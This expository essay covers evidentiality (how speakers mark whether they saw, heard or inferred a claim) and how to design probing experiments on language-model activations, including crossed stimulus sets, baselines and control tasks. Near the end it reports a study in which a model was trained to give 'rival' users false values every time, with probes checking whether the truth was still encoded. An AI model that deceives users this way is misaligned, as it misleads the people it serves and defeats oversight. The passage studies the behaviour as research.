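# Whether language models internally represent the source of their knowledge

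## How claims are known, and how activations are read

Linguists use the term evidentiality for the category that covers how a speaker knows what they claim. English speakers can leave this information out, but Turkish speakers normally have to include it. Şener (2011), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Turkish*, gives the example of three people who say that the sprinter Usain Bolt ran the 100 metres. One watched the race, and another heard about it on the television news. The third arrived late, found Bolt giving an interview, tired and sweating, and worked out that he had just run. In Turkish, the eyewitness uses one verb ending and the other two speakers use another.

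Large language models learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing, which are full of phrases such as "I saw", "she told me" and "it must have". Predicting this text well probably requires a model to distinguish between such phrases in some way. Its internal state might distinguish events a writer witnessed from events the writer only heard about, or it might distinguish only the words "I saw" from the words "I heard", which would be enough for most predictions. Another open question is whether a model's internal state, when it answers a question, carries any trace of whether the answer came from the text it was given or from its training.

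### Direct, reported and inferred

Evidentiality has three main values, or evidence types. De Haan, in *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, defines them by the speaker's basis for a claim. Evidence is direct if the speaker perceived the event, usually by sight; reported if another person told the speaker about it; and inferred if the speaker concluded that it happened from something available afterwards, such as a wet street. Şener follows an older classification by the linguist Thomas Willett that subdivides each type. It divides direct evidence into sight, hearing and the other senses; reported evidence into second-hand, third-hand and folklore; and inferred evidence into conclusions from visible results and conclusions from reasoning alone, such as when a commuter concludes from the timetable that the train has left.

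Some grammars divide evidence more finely than these three categories, and many divide it more coarsely. Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil, has endings for evidence from senses other than sight, which speakers use both for a motor they heard roaring and for a stomach ache they feel. De Haan surveyed 418 languages and found that 181 had no grammatical marking of evidentiality, 166 marked only indirect evidence, and 71 marked both direct and indirect evidence. None marked direct evidence alone. Most languages with indirect markers use a single form for both report and inference. The three-way division is therefore a linguist's scheme that many grammars with evidential marking do not follow.

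English grammar does not mark how a speaker knows a claim. English has words that do this, such as "reportedly", but they are optional. *Evidence from Evidentials* (Peterson and Sauerland, 2010) matches such words to situations. "Apparently, it's raining" fits a speaker who has seen someone come in with a wet umbrella, and "Reportedly, it's raining" fits one who has only heard it from someone else. The words can also be ambiguous. Someone listening to rain on the roof can say "I hear that it's raining", and so can someone who has been told about the weather over the phone, so only the situation shows whether the evidence is direct or reported.

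### The two Turkish pasts

A Turkish speaker who describes a past event chooses between the suffixes -DI and -mIş. The capital letters stand for sounds that adapt to their neighbours, so the verb *koş-* ("run") gives *koştu* and *koşmuş*, and *gel-* ("come") gives *geldi* and *gelmiş*. On the traditional account the forms line up with the evidence like this:

| Evidence type | What the speaker has | English, with an optional marker | Turkish |
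|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | watched the race | "I saw Bolt run" | *koştu* |
| Reported | heard the news | "Reportedly, Bolt ran" | *koşmuş* |
| Inferred | saw him sweating afterwards | "Apparently, Bolt ran" | *koşmuş* |

The suffix -mIş marks both report and inference. In an example from Meriçli's *Indirect Evidence in Denotation & Discourse*, a man named Hakan has come home early. A speaker who notices his briefcase in the living room and one who heard it from his sister would use the same sentence, with *gelmiş*. Other words in a sentence can show which meaning is intended. In Şener's judgement, adding *dün* ("yesterday") to the Bolt sentence removes the inferred reading, so a visitor who finds only "Go Usain Bolt!" placards on the stadium floor cannot use it, while someone who read about yesterday's race in the newspaper can. She concludes that Turkish has two suffixes that happen to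 sound alike, one for inference and one for report.

Linguists have argued for longer about the other suffix, -DI. Şener analyses it as a marker of direct evidence that also carries the past meaning. Johanson, in *Turkic indirectivity*, calls the idea that forms like *geldi* consistently signal direct experience "clearly fallacious". He considers them neutral, so a speaker who uses one does not indicate how they learned of the event. Meriçli agrees that -DI is a plain past tense and explains that it often sounds like eyewitness testimony because the speaker could have used -mIş and did not, which leads the listener to conclude that the evidence was better than second-hand. This conclusion is an implicature, which can disappear when the context changes, unlike a fixed part of a word's meaning.

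The birthplace examples seem to favour the plain-past side. Turkish speakers normally use -DI to say that Atatürk, the country's first president, was born in Thessaloniki, but -mIş for their own grandfather's birth, although their evidence is second-hand in both cases. An account on which -DI means "direct evidence" therefore needs an exception for famous facts. Meriçli points out that this exception would have to be graded, since speakers lean towards -mIş for the birthplace of the less familiar second president. Speakers can also use -mIş for something they see themselves, as when someone opens the door to an unexpectedly early visitor and says *Erken gelmişsin!* ("You're early!"). Meriçli proposes that -mIş marks evidence that is at best the second-best realistically available, which is broader than "not witnessed".

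Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, treat "direct" and "indirect" as useful descriptive labels for the two suffixes, not as a strict mapping. Researchers who study language models with Turkish sentences should probably do the same. Separating *koştu* from *koşmuş* shows only that a method can distinguish the two suffixes. If -DI is only a past tense, a model that knew Turkish perfectly would not treat every -DI sentence as eyewitness testimony, and a researcher who labelled the sentences that way would count the model's correct behaviour as error.

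An evidential marks the type of evidence that a particular person has for a claim. That person is normally the speaker in statements and usually the person addressed in questions. In another of Meriçli's examples, a father uses -mIş to ask the mother whether their child finished her yogurt, because he knows that she had to ask the babysitter. The evidence type is also separate from the claim. If a Turkish speaker says with -mIş that California legalised marijuana, a listener who replies "That's not true" disputes the legalisation. Korotkova observes in *The subjective heart of evidentiality* that the reply cannot mean that the speaker never heard or inferred this.

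### Certainty, reliability and presupposition

In ordinary speech, the type of evidence a speaker has correlates with several other properties, including confidence. People tend to be surer of what they saw than of what they heard, so a word that signals hearsay often signals doubt as well. De Haan defines the two separately, using "evidentiality" for the speaker's evidence and "epistemic modality" for the speaker's degree of confidence. A farmer who has only heard that a cow is ill will use -mIş but, as Meriçli notes, may believe the report without hesitation if the person who made it is trustworthy. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes someone who sees wet ground and passers-by with umbrellas, infers that it has rained, and then learns that a water-splashing festival is going on nearby. The person becomes less confident that it rained, though the evidence is still inferential.

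Not every linguist accepts such a clean separation. Matthewson (2020), in *Evidence type, evidence location, evidence strength*, defends the view that all evidentials have an epistemic modal component in their meaning. She still divides their evidential meaning into three dimensions: the type of evidence, whether the speaker witnessed the event itself or only its results, and how trustworthy the evidence is. A single word can combine values from several dimensions. In St'át'imcets, a Salish language, speakers use *lákw7a* when they have sensory evidence of an event but did not see it. A cook can use it when she smells the meat burning but not when she watches it burn. "Direct" evidence therefore includes different kinds, and the trustworthiness of evidence is closely related to the speaker's certainty but not identical to it.

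Source reliability differs from evidence type because it can vary within a single type. A text message from the town hall and a remark from the lady next door are both reports, but one source may be more reliable than the other. Karakaş and Şimşek vary the reliability of the source in an experiment on Turkish speakers and language models. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tests some sources with a history of seven correct reports out of eight and others with four out of eight. It varies the quality and independence of the current evidence separately from that history.

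The literature does not always separate how a claim is known from how reliable its source is. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to false statements in various wordings. They grouped three of these under "evidentiality": an appeal to an authority such as the World Factbook, a report of what "my brother believes", and "I've heard that". None of the three presents the speaker as a witness or as someone drawing an inference. They differ mostly in the source to which the claim is attributed. A model that reacts differently to the Factbook and to the brother may be responding to reliability, so its reaction is little evidence of whether it distinguishes seeing from hearing.

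Verbs also affect how strongly a speaker is committed to a claim. "Ana knows that the bridge is unsafe" commits the speaker to the danger more than "Ana said that the bridge is unsafe" does. Jhang describes this contrast as a classic difficulty for software that judges what follows from a sentence. The verb "know" presupposes its complement, meaning that it takes the truth of the embedded claim for granted, even when the verb is negated. "Ana doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe" still conveys that the bridge is unsafe, while "Ana didn't say that the bridge is unsafe" leaves the matter open. However, "know" doesn't specify how Ana found out, and she may have inspected the bridge or heard about it on the radio.

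English perception verbs combine the source of a claim with whether its truth is presupposed. "Ana saw that the bridge was unsafe" means she had direct evidence, and it presupposes that the bridge was unsafe. "Ana heard that the bridge was unsafe" means she had a report, and it does not presuppose that it was. A researcher who compares the two sentences changes both properties at once, and cannot tell from that comparison alone which one a model responded to. Presupposition is a confound here, meaning that it varies with the property being tested and could explain the result instead. Certainty and reliability are also confounds, and much of the work in this area consists of building sentences that hold them constant.

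### Three meanings of "source"

For a language model, the question "where does this knowledge come from?" can be about the text, the model's answer, or the model's training.

The source of a claim can mean how a speaker in the text knows it. In "My neighbour told me that the library is shut", the speaker's source is the neighbour's report. Linguists call this evidentiality, and a reader can identify the source without considering the model.

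A model can take an answer from the text in front of it (context knowledge), retrieve it from what training stored in its weights (parametric knowledge), or work it out from other information. Karakaş and Şimşek give a similar list: direct input, retrieved documents, parametric memory, inference and unsupported generation. To distinguish context from weights, researchers create conflicts between them. Du and colleagues give the example of telling a model that the capital of France is London and then asking it for the capital of France. The answer "London" follows the context, while "Paris" follows the weights. Outside such contrived cases, the sources mix. Given "Marta lives in the capital of France" and the question of which city Marta lives in, a model needs the context to know that she lives in the capital, its weights to know that the capital is Paris, and a small step of reasoning to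 combine the two.

These two questions are independent. Suppose the prompt reads "My neighbour told me that the capital of France is London". The speaker's evidence is a report whether the model answers "London" or "Paris", but the origin of the model's answer differs between the two cases. The origins also don't match the evidence types neatly. A prompt could be treated as a kind of seeing, but somebody wrote it, so it looks more like hearsay. Parametric knowledge has no good counterpart among the three types. The nearest human case is perhaps a person who knows a fact but has long forgotten where they learned it.

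The source of a model's knowledge can mean the training documents a fact came from. Many web pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, and training combines their effects in one set of weights. Researchers in a separate field study this by retraining models without particular documents, or by estimating how strongly each document pushed the weights towards a given answer. Being able to tell whether an answer came from the context or from the weights does not show which training documents contributed to it.

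### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Depending on the model, *koşmuş* might stay whole or become *koş* and *muş*. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list by mixing in information from other tokens' lists and by transforming each list on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

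Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer updates the activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one question to the next, while activations exist only as the model processes a particular input. Context knowledge and parametric knowledge must both pass through activations on the way to an answer, so researchers look there for a trace of where the answer came from.

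Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer, so a ten-token sentence produces about 1.3 million numbers. In models of this kind, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The word "reportedly" can therefore affect the activations at "ran" in "Reportedly, Bolt ran", but not in "Bolt ran, reportedly". In a typical Turkish sentence, the verb and its suffix come at the end, so the suffix cannot affect the activations at any earlier word.

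### The linear probe

Nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and see what they stand for. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight of its own, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For a list *h* with *d* numbers, the rule for two evidence types is:

predict "reported" if *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*h*<sub>d</sub> > *c*, and "direct" otherwise.

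For example, a probe that reads three activations might have weights (1, 0.5, −2) and a threshold of 0.2. The activations (2, −1, 0.5) give 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the probe predicts "reported". The activations (1, 1, 1) give 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is below the threshold, so it predicts "direct". To distinguish three evidence types, the probe computes one such sum per type and predicts the type with the largest sum.

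A researcher trains the probe by running hundreds or thousands of labelled sentences through the language model, recording the activations at a chosen layer and token, and using an optimisation procedure to adjust the probe's weights until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The language model does not change. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences not used in the fitting. Guessing would score about 50 per cent with two equally common types and about 33 per cent with three.

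Those held-out sentences are necessary because a perfect score on the sentences used to fit the probe is no evidence that it has found a real pattern. A linear probe divides the space of possible activations with a flat boundary. In 4,096 dimensions, such a boundary can almost always separate a few hundred points into any two groups, even if the labels are random. Even a high score on new sentences needs further controls before it supports a claim about evidentiality.

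### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label, but that information may be only the sentence's wording. If every reported sentence in the data contains "reportedly" and no direct sentence does, the probe only has to detect that word. A language model can hardly predict text without keeping some record of the words it has just processed, so the probe would score close to 100 per cent even on a model that doesn't represent hearsay itself.

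A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model encodes "reported" by making exactly one of two numbers positive, and "direct" by making both positive or both negative. The two numbers together distinguish the cases, but no weighted sum of them can. A linear probe can therefore show that information is present in a simple form, but not that it is absent.

Finding information in a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe may well recover whether a sentence began with a capital letter, even if the model would answer questions about the sentence the same way without that information. The same distinction applies to what a model writes. *What Counts as Evidence?* asks models which of two sources has the better record, and separately swaps the two records to measure how much the model's final judgement changes. A model could name the better source correctly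 every time and still give the same judgement after the swap.

The corresponding test for activations is an intervention, in which researchers change the activations during a run and check whether the output changes. If they push the activations for a hearsay sentence towards the pattern typical of eyewitness sentences and the model's answers don't change, the probe may have found a real pattern that had no detectable effect on those answers.

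## Building sentences that separate the source from its markers

An intervention can only test the pattern a probe has found, so researchers first need to know what that pattern represents. A probe that separates "I saw" from "Reportedly" may have learned only to detect those words, even if its score is high.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this problem in probes for a different property, the harmfulness of a request. The probes were simple classifiers trained on the last-layer activations of seven open models, and their accuracy was consistently above 98 per cent. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences scored above 95 per cent on most of the same data. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy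 on one set of requests fell from 99.5 to 20.6 per cent, because it still labelled most of the harmless versions as harmful. It had mostly learned how people phrase harmful requests, and its accuracy rose to 96 per cent when the researchers rephrased the harmless versions too.

The word-counting score suggested a problem, but confirming it required rewritten sentences. A study of evidentiality needs the same kind of rewriting, with some sentences that change the evidence but keep the words the same, and others that do the reverse.

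### From grammar tests to evidence types

Linguists isolate a feature with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in that feature. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" differ in one letter, and only the first is grammatical. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) credits Marvin and Linzen with introducing the method to the systematic evaluation of language models in 2018. A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

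*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) expanded this into 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair have equal length and differ in at most one item of vocabulary, because extra words and rare words lower a sentence's probability whether or not it is grammatical. A program generated the sentences by filling in templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Some were odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but this did little harm because both sentences in the pair were equally odd. GPT-2, the best model in the study, chose the grammatical sentence 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.6 per cent for individual human judges. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 61.2 per cent, when guessing would score 50, so patterns among neighbouring words account for part of any model's success.

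Researchers still use these pairs. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) combines them with similar Chinese and German sets, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses them to estimate which training sentences shaped a model's grammatical preferences. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that the templates often yield implausible sentences with little structural variety. That criticism is fair for any program-generated stimulus set, including the one below.

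BLiMP's minimal-pair method doesn't carry over directly to evidentiality. "Reportedly, the ferry left" and "Evidently, the ferry left" satisfy the BLiMP rules, since they have equal length and differ by one word. But both are grammatical, so neither is the right answer, and researchers have to look at activations instead of comparing probabilities. The bigger difficulty is that the sentences differ only in the evidential marker, so a probe can tell them apart only by that marker. To separate the evidence type from its markers, a researcher has to vary them independently, so that each marker occurs with each type.

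### One verb for perception and report

One can start with a word that already serves more than one evidence type, such as "hear". "I heard her leave" describes a perception, perhaps of footsteps and a door, while "I heard that she had left" describes a report. Özyıldız, Major and Maier study sentences of the second kind in *Communicative Reception Reports as Hear-say*. These sentences can name the sender: "John heard from Sue that Mary is retiring soon". Adding "from Sue" therefore tests whether a sentence describes a report, since "I heard from Sue her leave" is ungrammatical.

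A probe can't distinguish these two sentences by the verb, but it can still use the grammar that follows the verb. The report contains "that" and the perception does not. Alboiu and Hill, in *On Romanian Perception Verbs and Evidential Syntax*, describe a similar contrast in Romanian, where a reduced clause after a perception verb gives a direct reading and a full clause gives an indirect one. The form of the clause is therefore a kind of marker too, and the researcher has to vary it as well:

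| | Perception | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Without "that" | "I heard her leave" | "I heard she had left" |
| With "that" | "I could hear that she was leaving" | "I heard that she was leaving" |

This removes "that" as a cue but introduces two others, since "could" now occurs only with perception and "had" only with report. A strict annotator might also object that someone who "could hear that she was leaving" inferred it from the footsteps. Each fix to a set of marked sentences tends to create a smaller problem, so a researcher also needs sentences without any marker.

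### Situations in place of markers

If the situation makes clear how the speaker knows something, the claim itself can be the same sentence for every evidence type. Take "The ferry left at noon" and put a different context in front of it:

- **Direct:** "I was eating lunch on the pier. The ferry left at noon."
- **Reported:** "I was in bed when the harbour master rang with the day's news. The ferry left at noon."
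- **Inferred:** "I got to the pier at one, and the berth was empty. The ferry left at noon."

The last sentence is a plain assertion in all three, which also keeps presupposition constant. The contexts indicate the source less explicitly than markers do. For example, someone eating lunch on the pier could have been facing the other way. The researcher should therefore ask people how the speaker knows and drop the contexts on which they disagree. Warstadt and colleagues used a similar check for grammar. They kept a set of sentence pairs only if most judges agreed with the intended answer on at least four of five sample pairs.

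Ordinary words can become markers by accident. If every reported context contains a phone call, a probe can learn to detect the word "rang" instead of the source. The remedy is to put phones into the other contexts ("My phone rang while I was eating lunch on the pier") and empty berths into some of the reported ones.

Nearby words can strongly affect a reading of a model's activations. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a tool that reads a model's activations partway through its written reasoning about whether to walk or drive. The tool output "walk" in 12 of the 13 cases where only "walk" occurred nearby, and "drive" in three of the six where only "drive" did. Both groups are small, and the study treats single readings from them as uninterpretable, relying instead on the 89 of 110 readings that had both words nearby.

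### Matching the rest of the sentence

Certainty is probably the most important property to match, since it normally varies with the evidence type. A stimulus set can separate the two by pairing every evidence type with both "I'm sure" and "I think". A speaker who heard from the harbour master by phone can then say "I'm sure the ferry left at noon", and one who was having lunch on the pier can say "I think the ferry left at noon".

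Tense and person both need attention. Reported speech in English often shifts the tense backwards, as in "I heard that she had left", and first-person stories contain more eyewitness claims than news reports do. It can also be unclear whose evidence a marker describes. *When English complement clauses meet evidential adverbs* separates cases where the subject of the main clause is responsible for the evidence from cases where the writer is. In "Ana said that the ferry had apparently left", the inference could be Ana's or the writer's. The researcher should avoid such sentences or label them according to one particular person's evidence. "I" and "Ana" should also appear equally often with each type of source.

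Sentence length matters for a probe because it changes the position of the token at which the researcher reads the activations. Topic matters because some topics appear more often with certain kinds of evidence. Crime stories often use "allegedly", for example, so a probe trained on natural text might learn to recognise crime instead of the source of the information. Researchers can avoid this by pairing every event, such as the ferry's departure, with every evidence type.

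Three evidence types, two levels of certainty, two persons and two tenses give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of each event, so 50 events give 1,200 sentences. All 24 versions of an event should go together into either the training data or the test data, because a random split would put near copies of the training sentences in the test data.

### Quotations that are not evidence

Natural text avoids the stiffness of templates, but someone has to label it. Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2025) show in *FACTAPPEAL* that quoting a person is not enough to make a sentence "reported". They annotated 3,226 sentences from English-language news for whether each makes a factual claim and, if so, whether it cites a source as a reason to believe the claim. They call such a citation an epistemic appeal.

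Quotation marks are neither necessary nor sufficient for an appeal to evidence. In one example, Elon Musk comments on a successful test flight: "One day Starship will land on the rusty sands of Mars." The annotation is "fact without appeal", because the sentence reports what Musk said without using his authority as evidence that it will happen. A sentence stating that an unnamed study found peppermint oil to be antiseptic counts as an appeal, even though it has no quotation marks. About two thirds of the appeals in the dataset paraphrase their source.

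The distinction takes judgement. The two annotators' agreement on which words belonged to a fact with an appeal had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A probe trained on one annotator's labels would be unlikely to match the other's exactly.

The dataset's source labels also differ from evidence types. In one sentence, Megan Chadwick, a witness to a shooting, says that her husband saw a civilian take down the gunman. The dataset labels Chadwick "Witness", but on the most natural reading she is passing on what her husband told her. He had direct evidence of that moment, and the journalist's evidence is one step further removed than hers. The label "Direct Evidence" covers material that an article cites, such as footage and photographs, so the journalist may not have been at the scene. A probe that separated "Witness" from "Expert" in this dataset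 would be classifying kinds of sources, which is closer to source reliability than to the difference between seeing something and hearing about it.

A controlled set should include quotations with every type of evidence. For example, an eyewitness context can contain a quoted remark ("'Lovely day,' said the woman beside me on the pier") that isn't evidence that the ferry departed.

### The arithmetic of a crossed set

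Suppose a researcher has 100 sentences, half direct and half reported. The word "saw" occurs in 40 of the direct sentences, "reportedly" occurs in 40 of the reported ones, and the other 20 contain neither word. A probe that detects only these two markers classifies all 80 marked sentences correctly and, by guessing, about 10 of the other 20. It scores about 90 per cent without encoding anything else about evidence.

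Now suppose the researcher spreads the markers evenly over the types:

| Marker in the sentence | Telltale set: direct / reported | Crossed set: direct / reported |
|---|---|---|
| "saw" | 40 / 0 | 20 / 20 |
| "reportedly" | 0 / 40 | 20 / 20 |
| Neither | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Expected score from markers alone | 90% | 50% |

In the crossed set, any rule that depends only on the marker is right for half the sentences. To achieve this, the researcher has to attach some markers to a different claim. In "I watched the ferry leave with, reportedly, forty people on board", "reportedly" applies to the number of passengers, and the speaker still saw the ferry leave. In "The captain, whom I saw on Tuesday, rang to say that the ferry had left", the speaker saw the captain but was only told about the ferry.

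Some pairs can even use exactly the same words:

- "The ferry left at noon, as I saw, and the café shut at noon, as I heard."
- "The ferry left at noon, as I heard, and the café shut at noon, as I saw."

If the label is the source of the claim about the ferry, a classifier that only counts words gets identical input for both sentences and cannot exceed 50 per cent accuracy. To label both correctly, a classifier needs information about which source belongs to which claim.

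If a share *m* of the sentences has a telltale marker and the types are equally common, a probe that uses only markers scores *m* + (1 − *m*)/2 with two types and *m* + (1 − *m*)/3 with three. When *m* is 0.8, the score with three types is about 87 per cent. Even a small share of telltale markers can therefore raise average accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for unmarked sentences helps, provided there are enough of them. Someone guessing between two types on 20 sentences gets 14 or more right about 6 per cent of the time, so 70 per cent on so few would be weak evidence. With 400 unmarked sentences, guessing rarely scores more than five points above or below 50 per cent.

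### Reading the same final word

Researchers often read activations at a token that all their sentences share, such as the final full stop. This rules out the wording as an explanation only at the model's input. The list of numbers for a full stop is the same there whether the sentence began with "Reportedly" or "I saw", so a probe could do no better than chance at telling the two sentences apart.

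In later layers, however, attention can copy information from earlier tokens, such as "reportedly", to the full stop. Wang and colleagues probed the last token of each prompt because its activations combine information from the whole prompt. Ending every sentence with the same token therefore only prevents the probe from relying on differences in that token itself.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) measures how early a probe can read such information. In one version of the task, the prompt states that a hidden value is 0 or 1, and a probe on the prompt's final token could read the value by layer 4 of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google. In another version, the model has to work out the value from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to a perfect score. The comparison isn't exact, because the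 models learned or received the task in different ways. Jayabahu still takes the delay as evidence that the second probe wasn't reading a direct copy of a word in the prompt, but warns that the first might be.

The same comparison could be useful for evidentiality. If "reported" can be read at the full stop in an early layer when the sentence contains "reportedly", but only in a much later layer when the source type must be inferred from the situation, the early signal is probably a copy of the marker. The later signal would be more interesting, though it could still depend on words such as "rang".

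### Holding out markers and languages

A probe that has learned six markers will do well on new sentences that use the same six, so a stricter test uses markers that were absent from the training data. The researcher might train on "reportedly", "I was told", "I saw" and "I watched", and test on "word has it" and "before my eyes". A probe that had stored one association per training marker would perform at chance.

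A probe may succeed on new markers without having found a general category of hearsay. Language models tend to give words with similar meanings similar activations, so a probe for "reportedly" may respond to "allegedly" because the words are near synonyms. It would then have learned what hearsay words have in common beyond their spelling, but not a category that also covers the harbour master's phone call. The hardest test in English is therefore to train the probe on sentences with markers and test it on situations described without them.

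Researchers can also coin a marker. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) tested grammar with artificial words that did not occur in the rest of the training text. They used special tags instead of natural-looking nonsense because pieces of real words can reveal the answer. Their small models often failed to learn a word's grammar, even from as many as 100 training sentences that differed from the test sentence only in their other words. A study of an existing model would have to explain the coined word in the prompt. It could make "zev" mean "I was told this" in half the prompts and "I saw this" in the other half, so that the word carried no information about the source. The explanations would still contain ordinary markers, which limits what the test can show.

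Testing a probe on other languages goes a step further, because the marker's form changes as well as its spelling. Peterson and Sauerland give two examples. Quechua speakers can add *-si* to show that they heard something from someone else, and speakers of eastern Bulgarian dialects can mark hearsay by using a perfect verb form without its usual auxiliary. If a probe trained on English worked on such sentences, it could not be relying on English spelling. But a multilingual model might encode "reportedly" and its foreign counterparts in similar ways, so the probe could still be detecting the meaning that hearsay markers share.

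The Turkish suffix -mIş marks both report and inference, so a researcher has to use context to label sentences containing it. These sentences are also a useful test, because a probe can't rely on the suffix to distinguish report from inference.

### Checks on the classifier

A design that is balanced on paper can still contain unnoticed cues. The simplest check is to train a classifier on the text alone, typically on counts of words and word pairs, and compare its performance with the probe's. Many studies report the result as AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing.

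Comparing a probe with a word-count baseline can make its result less impressive. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.926 and 0.952 for detecting toxic text from the activations of two models, while word counts alone reached 0.903. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes sorted questions into six levels of difficulty with 90 per cent accuracy. A word-count classifier managed 73 per cent, far above the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. The paper treats the remaining gap as evidence that the activations hold more than surface wording, but the gap shows only that they hold more than the word-count classifier captured. Word counts largely miss word order and synonyms, which are also part of the wording.

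A better comparison uses sentences whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the abilities that a request calls for, on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes were right on the critical property 79 per cent of the time, and three text-only classifiers about 62 per cent. One of the three used sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's overall meaning produced by a separate model, so it was harder to beat than a classifier that only counts words. In a properly crossed set of evidential sentences, a word-count classifier should score close to chance. If it doesn't, the researcher needs to find the remaining cue before training any probe.

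Another check is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it on held-out sentences. It should do no better than guessing, and a higher score suggests a fault in the procedure, such as copies of test sentences in the training data. A more informative version shuffles labels only among sentences that share a suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's chain of reasoning can correct a wrong answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain do this more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled labels among activations from the same position, and the real probes beat the shuffled ones in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

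For evidentiality, the researcher can shuffle labels among sentences with the same marker. In the telltale set above, all 40 "saw" sentences are direct, so shuffling their labels changes nothing, and a probe trained on the shuffled data could still score about 90 per cent. The original 90 per cent would then be little evidence that the model represents the source. In the crossed set, the same shuffle should bring the score down to about 50 per cent.

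Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how accurate a probe can be just by memorising words. They tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

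A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on a control task with random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The more flexible probe could apparently have reached its score on the real task largely by memorising words. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although they also memorised a great deal.

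Researchers have raised two objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, so the control rewards memorising and doesn't resemble language. "I heard" has the same problem, since it can introduce a perception or a report. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe could do well on random labels even though other tests suggested that it was highly selective. It concludes that using random labels doesn't guarantee that the probe alone is learning the task, because the model's representations may help. Researchers still use control tasks, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses one to check whether word identity explains its results.

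An evidential version of the control task would give each marker a random label. With only eight markers, a probe could probably memorise the labels and score nearly 100 per cent on familiar markers, so selectivity would be close to zero whatever the model encodes. On held-out markers, memorised labels are useless, and the control score should fall to 50 per cent. With so few markers, testing on held-out markers is therefore far more informative than measuring selectivity on familiar ones.

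### Labels that always coincide

None of these checks on the classifier helps if two properties occur together in every training sentence. Suppose every reported sentence is also hesitant and every direct one is confident. The labels "reported" and "hesitant" then apply to the same sentences, so training on either label produces the same probe. Testing on more sentences of the same kind cannot show which property the probe measures.

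Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt states whether an access flag is 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for the value. The model should give allies the true value and rivals the opposite one. For allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained to detect the true value only on prompts with allies is also a probe for the required answer.

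When the user is a rival, the label for the truth is always the opposite of the label for the required answer. On a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer, which means it ranked true values almost perfectly in reverse. Its AUROC for the required answer must therefore be 0.994, so the low score for the truth does not by itself show that the model had hidden or lost it. A probe trained on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so the information was still there. This probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not test how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

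A probe meant to detect reports can learn to detect hesitation instead if every report in its training data is hesitant and every eyewitness claim is confident. Such a probe might then be tested on confident reports and hesitant eyewitness claims. If it classifies 10 per cent of these correctly by source, it classifies 90 per cent correctly by hesitation. A researcher who looked only at the first figure might conclude that the model ignores evidence type, even though the training sentences never separated evidence type from hesitation. Both the training data and the test should include all four combinations of source and confidence.

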